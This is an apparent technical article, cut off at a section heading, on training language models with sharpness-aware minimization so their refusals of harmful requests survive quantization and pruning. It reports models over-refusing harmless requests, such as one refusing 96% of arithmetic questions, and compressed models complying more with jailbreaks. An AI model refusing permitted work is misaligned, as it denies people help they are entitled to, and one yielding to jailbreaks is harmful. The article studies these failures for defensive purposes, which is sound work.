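# Sharpness-Aware Minimization of Refusal and Harmlessness Losses in Language Models

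## Background: refusal training, compressed models and flat losses

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a method of training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. SAM adjusts the weights so that the loss also stays low when they shift slightly in the worst possible direction. Researchers have applied SAM and several close relatives to the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They hope the model will still refuse after compression, which usually means rounding its weights to a few bits each or setting many of them to zero.

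Most people who run a chat model on their own laptop or phone run a compressed one. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a third party usually makes a copy of the published model with 4 bits per weight, often with a single command, and checks at most that the copy is still capable. Capability is a poor check on refusal, because a model can keep the first while losing much of the second. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that nine of 51 versions kept their quality while their refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

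A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how other people compress them. Safer compression methods exist, but they help only if the person compressing the model chooses to use them. For example, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, added a safety term to the compression step. Their 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on a safety question set, against 57.5% for the best conventional method and 62.6% for the uncompressed model. The developer does control training, which explains the interest in models whose refusals would survive any reasonable compression method. The concern is that people who compress a model for ordinary reasons may get one that refuses less. Neither approach would stop someone who wants a harmful model, since, as Kaya points out, anyone with the weights can remove the safety training directly.

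### Two losses that teach refusal

The simplest refusal training takes a harmful request, pairs it with a written refusal, and raises the probability that the model gives to that refusal. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the refusal, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y_t$, given the request and the tokens before it. If every refusal token already has a probability near 1, the loss is near zero.

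Developers rarely train on refusals alone. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum, with weight $\alpha$ on harmful requests answered with refusals and $1-\alpha$ on harmless requests answered helpfully. Here, "safety loss" means the refusal part of this objective, and "overall loss" means the loss on the whole mixture or on general text. Small shifts in a model's weights can barely change one of these losses while changing the other a lot, so evidence about the overall loss does not necessarily apply to refusals.

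The other common safety loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to train on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Each training example holds a request and two replies, one preferred and one rejected. For safety training, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes, the preferred reply can be a refusal and the rejected one can contain the harmful content. With $y^s$ for the safe reply and $y^h$ for the harmful one, the loss on one example is

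$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^s) - g(y^h)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, $g(y)$ is how far the log-probability of a reply has risen above its value under that reference, $\beta$ sets how strongly a gap between the replies counts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the safe reply gains ground on the harmful one.

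That formula depends only on the gap, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this makes DPO a weak method for teaching refusal. They show that the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of each training step, has a multiplier that shrinks as the two replies separate. The multiplier starts at one half and falls below 0.05 by the time the quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches 3, at which point training barely raises the refusal's probability. Their alternative returns to the NLL of a refusal, but places the opening tokens of a harmful reply before it, so that the model learns to break off a harmful reply partway.

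A DPO loss can be low, and barely change under small weight shifts, while the refusal is still not very probable. The flatness of the NLL and the flatness of the DPO loss are therefore different measurements, even on the same model.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The standard measure of whether a model still refuses is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a response a judge rates as harmful. A lower ASR means a safer model. The name is a little misleading because the "attack" is often just a harmful request with no trick in it.

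The measured ASR depends a good deal on the judge. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and counted a reply without any as a successful attack. This takes little compute, but it also counts nonsense from a badly damaged model as a success. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, used a similar phrase rule alongside two trained classifiers. The three judges gave ASRs of 0.133, 0.107 and 0.083 on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 0.228, 0.210 and 0.183 after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. The levels differ, but the rise is roughly ten percentage points under each judge. The gap between judges was wider in Kaya's experiments. When Qwen2.5-3B was given the start of a compliant reply, a language-model judge found harm in 21% of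 replies, compared with 38% under Kaya's own labels, largely because many replies reached the length limit just as they began to comply. Comparing changes under one judge is therefore safer than comparing levels across papers.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs measuring too. Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training and taught it to refuse, mixing in ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Its ASR on the SORRY-Bench prompts fell from 86% to 1.4%, but it also refused 96% of a set of school arithmetic questions, none of which it had refused before. They argue that the model learns to associate refusal with harmless wording in the harmful training requests, such as "Can you help me", as well as with the harmful part. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with harmless requests built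 from that same wording, again with helpful answers, arithmetic refusals dropped to 1% and the ASR rose only to 8%.

Compression can produce a milder version of the same trade-off. Kaya found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal training) 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. It also refused harmless requests written in a jailbreak's style 5.7 points more often. The copy had therefore not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although its lower attack success rate (ASR) alone would suggest an improvement.

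### Compression as a shift in the weights

Post-training quantization stores the weights of a finished model in fewer bits, without retraining. With 4 bits there are sixteen possible codes, 0 to 15. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, cuts each row of a weight matrix into groups of neighbouring weights, lays sixteen evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight in the group, and moves every weight to the closest level. The documentation of MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, gives this recipe, which at 4 bits comes to

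$$s = \frac{\max w - \min w}{15}, \qquad q_i = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i - \min w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat w_i = \min w + s\,q_i$$

where $s$, the scale, is the spacing between levels, $q_i$ is the stored code and $\hat w_i$ is the weight that the compressed model actually uses.

If a group's weights run from −0.08 to 0.07, the range is 0.15 and the levels are 0.01 apart. A weight of 0.034 lies 11.4 steps above the bottom, gets code 11, and comes back as 0.03, an error of −0.004. No weight in this group can move by more than half a step, 0.005. If the largest weight were 0.67 instead, the levels would be 0.05 apart, the same 0.034 would come back as 0.02, and the largest possible error would be five times as large. Rounding in groups keeps this damage local because a large weight in one group does not widen the steps in the others, as *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) explains.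 Smaller groups round more finely but take more storage, because each needs its own scale and starting point. In Kaya's builds, groups of 64 took 4.5 bits per weight in total and groups of 32 took 5.

More elaborate quantizers such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose the rounding that changes each layer's output as little as possible. Wee and colleagues object that such objectives do not account for behaviour learned in safety training. Quantizers can round activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each input, as well as weights. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both.

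Magnitude pruning is cruder. It picks a threshold $\tau$, high enough that the desired share of the weights falls below it (half, say), and deletes those:

$$\hat w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |w_i| \le \tau \\ w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rounding and pruning both replace the trained weights $\theta$ with $\theta + \Delta$, where the error vector $\Delta$ has one entry, $\Delta_i = \hat w_i - w_i$, for every weight. Rounding changes nearly every weight by at most half a step, whereas pruning changes only the weights it deletes, each by its full size. With a pruning threshold of 0.04, the 0.034 in the example would become zero, an error more than eight times its rounding error.

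To check that this description leaves out nothing important, Kaya added the rounding error to the original 16-bit weights instead of running the real 4-bit format. The resulting models' first token matched the real compressed model's on at least 99.5% of prompts, and they showed the same changes in refusal. Activation rounding error varies with the prompt, so no fixed $\Delta$ can represent all of W4A4.

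The Euclidean length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$, is an unreliable guide to damage. For a given number of deleted weights, magnitude pruning produces the shortest possible $\Delta$. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes this as minimizing the wrong objective, because the effect of an error on a layer's output also depends on the inputs that the weight multiplies. Chhabra and Khalili's refusal results are consistent with this explanation. When they deleted half the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat, magnitude pruning raised the ASR on plain harmful requests from 0.16 to 0.60. Wanda, which also takes the size of each weight's inputs into account, raised it only to 0.17, although its $\Delta$ cannot be shorter than the one from magnitude pruning.

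### The flatness hypothesis

Sharpness is how much a loss rises when the weights shift by a small bounded amount. In its worst-case form, for a loss $L$ and a perturbation radius $\rho$,

$$S_\rho(\theta) = \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta)$$

where $\epsilon$ ranges over all shifts no longer than $\rho$. A region of weights is flat when this number is small. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, train against the worst-case loss in this expression, with a preference loss such as DPO as $L$. Liu and colleagues instead measure the average rise over random shifts, a gentler standard, since a few very bad directions hardly affect an average.

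The case for flattening the safety loss is short. If $\Delta$ is no longer than $\rho$, then by definition the compressed model's safety loss is at most $L(\theta) + S_\rho(\theta)$. Make both terms small and the compressed model should still refuse. Liu and colleagues suspect that current models fail here because their training leaves them beside a "sharp or overfitted safety boundary", where a small step is enough to turn refusal into compliance. The argument needs three things to be true:

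1. Training can flatten the safety loss.
2. Compression errors fall within the region that training flattened.
3. A flat safety loss means that refusals persist.

Establishing whether training can flatten the loss is hard because a shift of the weights has billions of entries, and nobody can search all possible shifts for the worst one. SAM estimates the worst shift with a single step along the gradient, so a low measured sharpness may only mean that the estimate missed a direction in which the loss rises more.

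The claim about compression errors depends partly on whether the error $\Delta$ is shorter than the radius. The bound covers every direction within the radius, including the one a quantizer produces. Beyond the radius there is no guarantee, and the direction of $\Delta$ starts to matter. Kaya's experiments suggest that it matters a good deal. Shuffled or random errors of the same size as the rounding error changed refusal by close to zero on average, while the real rounding error changed it clearly in two of three models. A model that withstands random noise of the right size may therefore still refuse differently after rounding.

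A flat safety loss might not preserve refusals, because the loss is an average over tokens and prompts, while a refusal can depend on a single word. Suppose a refusal is 30 tokens long and compression cuts the probability of its first token from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the other tokens' probabilities. The NLL rises by about 0.81, or less than 0.03 per token, which is easy to miss in an average. But the model now starts its reply differently three times in five, perhaps with another wording of the refusal or with "Sure". The loss also covers only the requests in the training set, and people create jailbreaks by looking for requests outside it.

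## How sharpness-aware minimization works on a safety loss

SAM began as a way to make image classifiers more accurate on new images. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) used it to cut one network's test error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from 2.2% to 1.6%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (Bahri, Mobahi and Tay, 2021) applied it to fine-tuning T5, a family of text models with 77 million to 3 billion weights. SAM raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, at every model size, though each result came from a single run. The 250-million-weight model's score, for example, rose from 75.3 to 78.5.

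Neither paper dealt with refusals or compression. But the method works on any loss with a gradient, including the NLL of a refusal or a DPO loss that favours safe replies. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

The inner maximum is the same worst-case loss that appears in the definition of sharpness.

### One training step

A step on a refusal loss starts with a batch of harmful requests and their written refusals. The first pass computes the ordinary gradient $g = \nabla L(\theta)$. To estimate the worst shift, Foret and colleagues replace the loss near $\theta$ with a straight-line approximation:

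$$L(\theta + \epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + g \cdot \epsilon$$

Among all shifts no longer than $\rho$, the one that makes $g \cdot \epsilon$ largest points along the gradient and uses the full length:

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

For a refusal loss, this is the direction in which the refusals in the batch lose probability fastest. A second pass computes the gradient at the shifted weights, $g' = \nabla L(\theta + \hat\epsilon)$. The algorithm then removes the shift and applies that second gradient to the original weights, with learning rate $\eta$:

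$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g'$$

The second gradient roughly doubles the computation. Because $\hat\epsilon$ depends on $\theta$, the exact gradient of $L(\theta + \hat\epsilon)$ has an extra term containing second derivatives. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save time. When they kept it in an initial experiment, performance got worse, which surprised them.

Sharpness-aware minimization computes the gradient $g'$ at nearby weights and applies it at $\theta$. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that this helps because $g'$ points more nearly towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood than $g$ does, so a step in the opposite direction moves the weights away from it more directly. They warn against the common explanation that stepping downhill from the worst point must lower the worst loss. A gradient from a very distant point would carry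 almost no information about the loss around $\theta$.

The algebra for a loss with constant curvature makes this concrete. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, then

$$g' = g + \rho\,\frac{Hg}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

and SAM multiplies the part of the gradient along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1 + \rho c/\lVert g\rVert$. With $\rho = 0.05$ and a gradient of length 1, the multiplier is 6 where the curvature is 100 and 1.05 where it is 1. The update is dominated by the directions in which the loss bends most.

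However, the approximation is rough. Chen and Zhou plotted the loss around an image classifier during training and found that $g'$ often pointed well away from the true maximum, by an amount that varied as training went on. Taking several uphill steps before computing the second gradient can make the direction worse.

### Slope, curvature and the choice between two minima

Yang and colleagues expand the worst-case safety loss to second order:

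$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon) \;\approx\; L(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert g\rVert + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of $H$, is the curvature in the most curved direction. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the second-order estimate, and the two are equal only when the gradient points in that direction.

The slope term $\rho\lVert g\rVert$ is larger than the curvature term when $\lVert g\rVert$ exceeds $\rho\lambda_{\max}/2$. For $\rho = 0.05$, the default that Foret and colleagues recommend, that threshold is 2.5 if the largest curvature is 100 and 0.025 if it is 1. Early in training, when gradients are large, SAM mostly penalizes steepness. Near a minimum, the gradient vanishes and leaves only the curvature term. Halving the radius $\rho$ halves the slope term but cuts the curvature term to a quarter.

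Suppose training could end at either of two minima. One has a safety loss of 0.01 and a largest curvature of 100, and the other has a loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training favours the first, whose loss is five times lower. At $\rho = 0.05$, though, the worst nearby losses are

$$0.01 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05)^2(100) = 0.135 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05)^2(1) \approx 0.051$$

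so SAM's objective favours the second. This depends on the radius. Below about $\rho = 0.028$ the sharp minimum has the lower worst-case loss as well, and SAM would agree with ordinary training.

At the bottom of either minimum, the gradient is zero and the formula for $\hat\epsilon$ divides zero by zero, so SAM's effect comes from the steps before that point. Suppose the sharp minimum is a one-dimensional bowl, $L = 0.01 + 50x^2$, and training starts at $x = 0.01$ with a learning rate of 0.01. An ordinary step lands on the bottom. SAM takes its gradient at $x = 0.06$, where the slope is 6 rather than 1, and overshoots to $x = -0.05$. It then alternates between $0.05$ and $-0.05$, always at a loss of 0.135. In the flat bowl, the same settings bring the weight to within 0.0003 of the bottom. In a network with billions of weights, this bouncing can carry the model out of a sharp valley and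 into a flatter one. SAM with a fixed radius therefore may not settle at a minimum, and *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) states a result of this kind in its title.

Yang and colleagues turn the expansion around to estimate how far the weights can move before the safety loss passes a danger level $\tau$. Near a minimum that distance is

$$\delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau - L(\theta))}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

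With $\tau = 0.1$, the sharp minimum in the example tolerates a shift of 0.042 and the flat one a shift of 0.32. On Llama-3-8B, the largest measured curvature was 15.0 after plain DPO and 6.2 after the sharpness-aware version. If both models had the same margin $\tau - L$, the safe distance would be about 1.5 times as long for the sharpness-aware model. This modest gain assumes that the curvature stays constant out to $\delta$ and that refusals fail at a particular value of the loss.

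### Applying the worst case to safety alone

When refusals are only part of the training mixture, the simplest way to use SAM is to apply it to everything at once:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\big[L_{\text{help}}(\theta+\epsilon) + \lambda\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\epsilon)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{help}}$ is the loss on helpful answers to harmless requests and $\lambda$, with no subscript, is simply the weight on safety. The alternative is to ask for flatness only in the safety loss:

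$$\min_\theta \Big[L_{\text{help}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\epsilon)\Big]$$

An update for this combined objective adds the ordinary helpfulness gradient at $\theta$ to $\lambda$ times the safety gradient at $\theta + \hat\epsilon$, where $\hat\epsilon$ comes from the safety gradient alone. (A developer can narrow the target further by shifting only some of the weights.)

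The two objectives can train against very different shifts. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 1 and the weighted safety gradient has length 0.1, at right angles to it. SAM on the mixture produces a shift of length 0.05 that moves only 0.005 in the direction that harms refusals, while the combined objective's shift moves the full 0.05 in that direction. Raising $\lambda$ turns the mixture's shift towards the direction that harms refusals, whereas in the combined objective $\lambda$ affects only how strongly training responds to the safety loss.

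The gradients of the helpfulness and safety losses can also oppose each other. A weight change that makes the model refuse everything raises the helpfulness loss and lowers the safety loss. If that direction dominates the mixture's gradient, SAM will train the model to withstand shifts towards over-refusal but never perturb the weights towards harmful compliance. The combined objective, by contrast, doesn't protect against over-refusal, because it flattens only the safety loss and can leave the helpfulness loss sharp. Compression changes the weights used for both harmful and harmless requests, and Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did drift towards refusing harmless ones.

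Yang and colleagues avoid the choice by training on safety preferences only, so their objective is the worst-case term with no separate helpfulness loss.

### When the safety loss is nearly zero

Written refusals tend to be similar, and a model can learn to predict them almost perfectly. The gradient of the safety loss then becomes very small, but dividing by $\lVert g\rVert$ still rescales it to length $\rho$. Yang and colleagues add $10^{-12}$ to the denominator, which prevents division by zero but otherwise leaves this rescaling in place.

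Scaling up a short gradient is useful if the gradient is accurate. With a single DPO pair, the shrinking multiplier that Zhao and colleagues described cancels out of $\hat\epsilon$, so the shift keeps its full size and still lowers the safe reply's lead. The second gradient uses the multiplier at the shifted weights. If the shift reduces the quantity inside $\sigma$ from 3 to 2, the multiplier rises from 0.047 to 0.119, so the pair has about two and a half times as much influence on training, other things being equal.

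The method works less well when the gradient is mostly noise. A batch holds only a few of the possible harmful requests, so its gradient differs from the average over all of them. If the average gradient has length 0.01 and the sampling noise has length 0.1, about 99% of the squared length of $\hat\epsilon$ is noise. Each step takes as much computation as before but trains the model against a nearly random shift, which was a poor substitute for rounding error in Kaya's experiments. Bahri and colleagues computed the shift from a quarter of each batch to save time. That worked well for question answering, but it doubles the sampling noise, so the time saved may not be worth it for a refusal loss that is already near zero.

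*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applies SAM to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. To deal with noisy gradients, it subtracts the mean from the gradient before using it, applies SAM only at intervals, and shrinks $\rho$ over the course of training. A developer could also compute the safety gradient on a larger batch, or skip the shift whenever the gradient's length is below a threshold.

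Some of this noise may be useful, because when the gradient has nearly vanished, the prompts with the least secure refusals contribute most to it, and those are the ones worth training on. Foret and colleagues got better accuracy when each processor computed its own shift from a small part of the batch. But compression by rounding adds the same error $\Delta$ to the weights for every prompt, so a shift computed over many prompts matches it more closely.

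A near-zero loss also makes the second-order expansion misleading. In a two-way choice where the refusal's opening token has probability 0.999, the NLL is 0.001, and its slope and curvature with respect to the score gap between the two tokens are both about 0.001 in size. If a weight shift reduces that gap by 8, the expansion predicts that the loss will rise by 0.04, but it actually rises by 1.38, and the refusal token's probability falls to about 0.25. The measured curvature at $\theta$ can therefore be low even when the loss rises steeply a little further away.

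### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which describes training against harmful weight shifts, appeared six months before SAM. It concerns image classifiers that must withstand adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. Training on such images helps, but the classifier remains much less robust on images it wasn't trained on. Under attack, one classifier correctly classified 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images.

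The proposed method perturbs images and weights together:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i\rVert \le r} \ell\big(\theta + v;\, x_i', y_i\big)$$

where $x_i'$ is an altered version of image $x_i$, $y_i$ is its correct label, $r$ limits the alteration and $v$ is the weight shift. Each image gets its own alteration, but all of them share one $v$. As in SAM, a single uphill step is enough to find $v$, and the update returns to the original weights afterwards. The equivalent for a language model would be to rewrite each harmful request as a jailbreak and then shift the weights to make the refusals of all those jailbreaks as unlikely as possible.

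In these experiments, flatter models had smaller gaps between training and test robustness, but the flattest was not the most robust because its developers stopped training before it became very robust even on the training images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight shifts improved robustness to altered images but large ones reduced it, and suggests that the network used up capacity resisting the shifts.

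The 2020 paper also describes TRADES, an earlier method whose objective has the same form as the combined safety objective. TRADES adds a weighted worst-case term to the ordinary loss on unaltered images, and the weight controls the tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

### Rescaled weights and adaptive SAM

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected to the whole idea of sharpness because rescaling a network's weights can change sharpness without changing the network's outputs. Many networks use rectified units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 3 and dividing the next layer's by 3 changes the curvature of the loss but leaves every output the same. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature arbitrarily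 large. Language models with other kinds of units can be rescaled in similar ways, for instance between the value and output matrices in each attention layer.

The effect appears in a loss with only two weights, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(3, \tfrac{1}{3})$ both give a product of 1, so they represent the same model and have zero loss. At a minimum, the largest curvature is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 at the first point and 9.1 at the second.

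Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, responded with adaptive SAM, which measures each shift relative to the weight it applies to. The limit becomes $\lVert \epsilon / |\theta| \rVert \le \rho$, with the division done weight by weight, and the approximate worst shift, in the form that *SAMSON* (2022) gives, is

$$\hat\epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{\theta_i^2\, g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \theta_j^2 g_j^2}}$$

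If two weights have equal gradients and one is eight times as large as the other, the larger weight shifts 64 times as far. In the two-weight example, the relative curvature is 2 at both points, as it should be, because both points represent the same model. Kwon and colleagues found that, across image classifiers trained with different settings, the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test performance rose from 0.174 to 0.636 when they used the adaptive measure.

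Part of the original objection is weaker when the concern is compression, because compression changes the weights and sensitivity to those changes matters directly. Dinh and colleagues were asking whether flat models do better on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds synthetic tasks on which sharp and flat models both generalize perfectly.

Plain sharpness still depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose we triple one layer's weights and divide the next layer's by 3. In the first layer, the gaps between round-to-nearest's levels triple, and so do the rounding errors, but the division in the next layer cancels the change. The original and rescaled models therefore give the same outputs after rounding, even though their plain sharpness can differ several-fold. Comparing plain sharpness across models could easily mislead.

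Adaptive SAM removes that discrepancy but still models rounding imperfectly. It barely shifts the smallest weights, whereas rounding can move a small weight in a group by as much as a large one. Scaling the shifts by the overall magnitude of each group's weights would match rounding more closely, and Kwon and colleagues define such a version for the filters in image networks.

### Lower sharpness by a spurious route

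The early success with T5 came from fine-tuning. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on web text. SAM lowered the curvature but did worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer, despite using twice the computation per step.

Their explanation starts from the two factors in the gradient:

$$g = J^{\top} r$$

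$J$ describes how the model's output scores, or logits, change with its weights, and $r$ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Training can reduce sharpness by making the scores depend more smoothly on the weights, which is what SAM's users want. It can also reduce sharpness by pushing the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, because the loss curves less when the model is very confident, whether or not it is right. Singh and colleagues call this second route spurious. They found that the two routes contributed comparably in image models for most of training, while in language models the second accounted for nearly all of the effect and the two usually worked against each other.

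Functional-SAM, their fix, takes $J$ from the shifted weights and $r$ from the original ones, so that the update is $J(\theta+\hat\epsilon)^{\top} r(\theta)$. Ordinary SAM takes both from the shifted weights. They also rescale the shift, weight by weight, using statistics that AdamW already keeps about gradient sizes. For a model with 24 million weights, the results were:

| Training method | Loss on held-out text | Largest curvature |
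|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 |
| Functional-SAM with rescaled shift | 3.63 | 6.20 |

The model trained with SAM was the flattest but performed the worst. At 1.2 billion weights, rescaled Functional-SAM outperformed AdamW, with a loss of 2.61 against 2.63, while plain SAM failed numerically in the same setting.

Refusal training looks vulnerable to the same effect. Suppose the model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.9 in a two-way choice, and training then doubles every weight in the output layer. The probability rises to 0.988. The curvature that comes from the output probabilities falls by about 87% for the output layer and by nearly half for the layers before it. But rounding errors in the output layer also double, so the compressed model ranks its tokens exactly as it would have without the doubling, and its replies stay the same if it always picks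 the most likely token.

This is a reason to be cautious about the curvatures Yang and colleagues measured. Plain DPO, which has no flatness term, had already lowered the largest curvature from 25.2 in the base model to 15.0. Some of the further drop to 6.2 may likewise reflect a better-fitted or more confident model.

Confidence in a refusal does protect it if the confidence comes from a wider gap between the refusal and its alternatives, relative to the size of the errors. Functional-SAM may also suit this setting less well than it suits training from scratch. Once a model has learned its refusals, $r(\theta)$ is close to zero, and so is the whole Functional-SAM update. Ordinary SAM can still improve the model then because it recomputes $r$ at the shifted weights, where a refusal may be failing.

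### Perturbing the output layer during DPO

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM to address a fault in DPO. Training can lower the loss while making the preferred reply less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. The lost probability tends to go to whatever output was already most likely. When the preferred reply is a refusal, DPO can therefore make the model refuse less.

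They analyse this in a simplified model in which training adjusts only the output layer. Let $e_k$ be the part of the prediction error along a direction in which the loss, as a function of the output scores, has curvature $\lambda_k$. One SAM step changes it approximately as follows:

$$e_k \leftarrow \big(1 - \eta\mu\,[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2]\big)\, e_k$$

where $\mu$ is the squared length of the input to the output layer and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled radius. Pushing a rejected reply down acts like a negative $\eta$, which makes the errors grow, fastest where the curvature is high. Giving $\tilde\rho$ the same negative sign slows that growth, because its term then works against the first one. In ordinary DPO code, which keeps the learning rate positive and reverses the sign of the loss on the rejected reply, this corresponds to a normal positive $\rho$.

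The practical method, logits-SAM, shifts only the weights of the output layer. This changes the output scores with little overhead, since the output layer held 4.6% of the trained weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. The radius $\rho$ has to be far smaller than usual. On a dialogue dataset, a judge preferred Pythia's replies to those of the model before DPO 70.5% of the time with plain DPO, 72.3% with logits-SAM at $\rho = 10^{-4}$, and 65.5% at $\rho = 10^{-2}$.

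Luo and colleagues also tested refusals by training Gemma-2B-IT on SORRY-Bench prompts. The model refused 72.3% of the held-out harmful prompts before training, 70.8% after plain DPO and 75.4% after DPO with logits-SAM. Filtering out the training pairs most likely to cause the fault gave 78.5%, and combining filtering with logits-SAM gave 87.7%. All five percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 65. If the test set had 65 prompts, logits-SAM added three refusals to plain DPO and six to the filtered version, so the second gain is more persuasive. These rates are for uncompressed models. Rounding also disturbs all the layers below the output layer, and logits-SAM does not perturb those layers during training.

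## Choosing what to perturb: all weights, safety-related weights or activations

Ordinary SAM shifts every trainable weight, and logits-SAM shifts only the output layer. A developer can also shift only the weights that seem to matter for safety, or leave the weights alone and shift the activations. The choice matters because the radius $\rho$ limits the length of the whole shift. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the part of it that belongs to the safety-related weights has length 0.3. Ordinary SAM then moves those weights by only $0.3\rho$, whereas a shift restricted to them moves them by the full $\rho$. However, the restricted shift does nothing to keep the loss flat in the other weights.

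### Finding safety-related neurons with a probe

Yang and colleagues' method, ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimization), perturbs only 1% of the model's neurons. They argue that requiring flatness across all weights restricts those that have little to do with safety, and that this makes the model less robust to harmful requests unlike those in its training data.

To choose them, Yang and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They feed the model replies that a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, labels safe or unsafe. They then record $h$, the final layer's value of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The probe is a single direction $p$ that minimizes

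$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{-y\langle p,\,h\rangle}\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for one label and $-1$ for the other, and $\langle p, h\rangle$ is the inner product. The model's own weights don't change at this stage.

A neuron here is a unit in one of the feed-forward blocks, which alternate with the attention blocks. When neuron $j$ is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector $v_j$, its value vector, to the residual stream. The score

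$$s_j = |\langle v_j,\, p\rangle|$$

is high if the neuron pushes the residual stream strongly along the probe direction, towards either "safe" or "unsafe". The 1% of neurons with the highest scores form the set $S$, which stays fixed for the rest of training. (An appendix describes the score as a cosine similarity, which would ignore the length of $v_j$.)

This may not find the weights responsible for refusing. The probe learns to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, which differ partly in vocabulary. When Yang and colleagues translated the probe for LLaMA-3.2-3B into tokens, nearly half of the top 20 were swear words or sexual terms. For LLaMA-3-8B, many were fragments of computer code.

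Perturbing the neurons gives better evidence for the selection. The top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for over 80% of the rise in the worst-case loss, and the top 1% accounted for over 90%. Random sets of the same size accounted for much less. For a small shift, the worst-case rise is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. If a group accounts for 80% of the rise, its part of the gradient would have 80% of the full gradient's length, or 64% of its squared length, which is still a large share for so few neurons. But the ranking contains only value vectors, so this test can't measure how much the attention weights contribute.

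### The ShaPO update and its two versions

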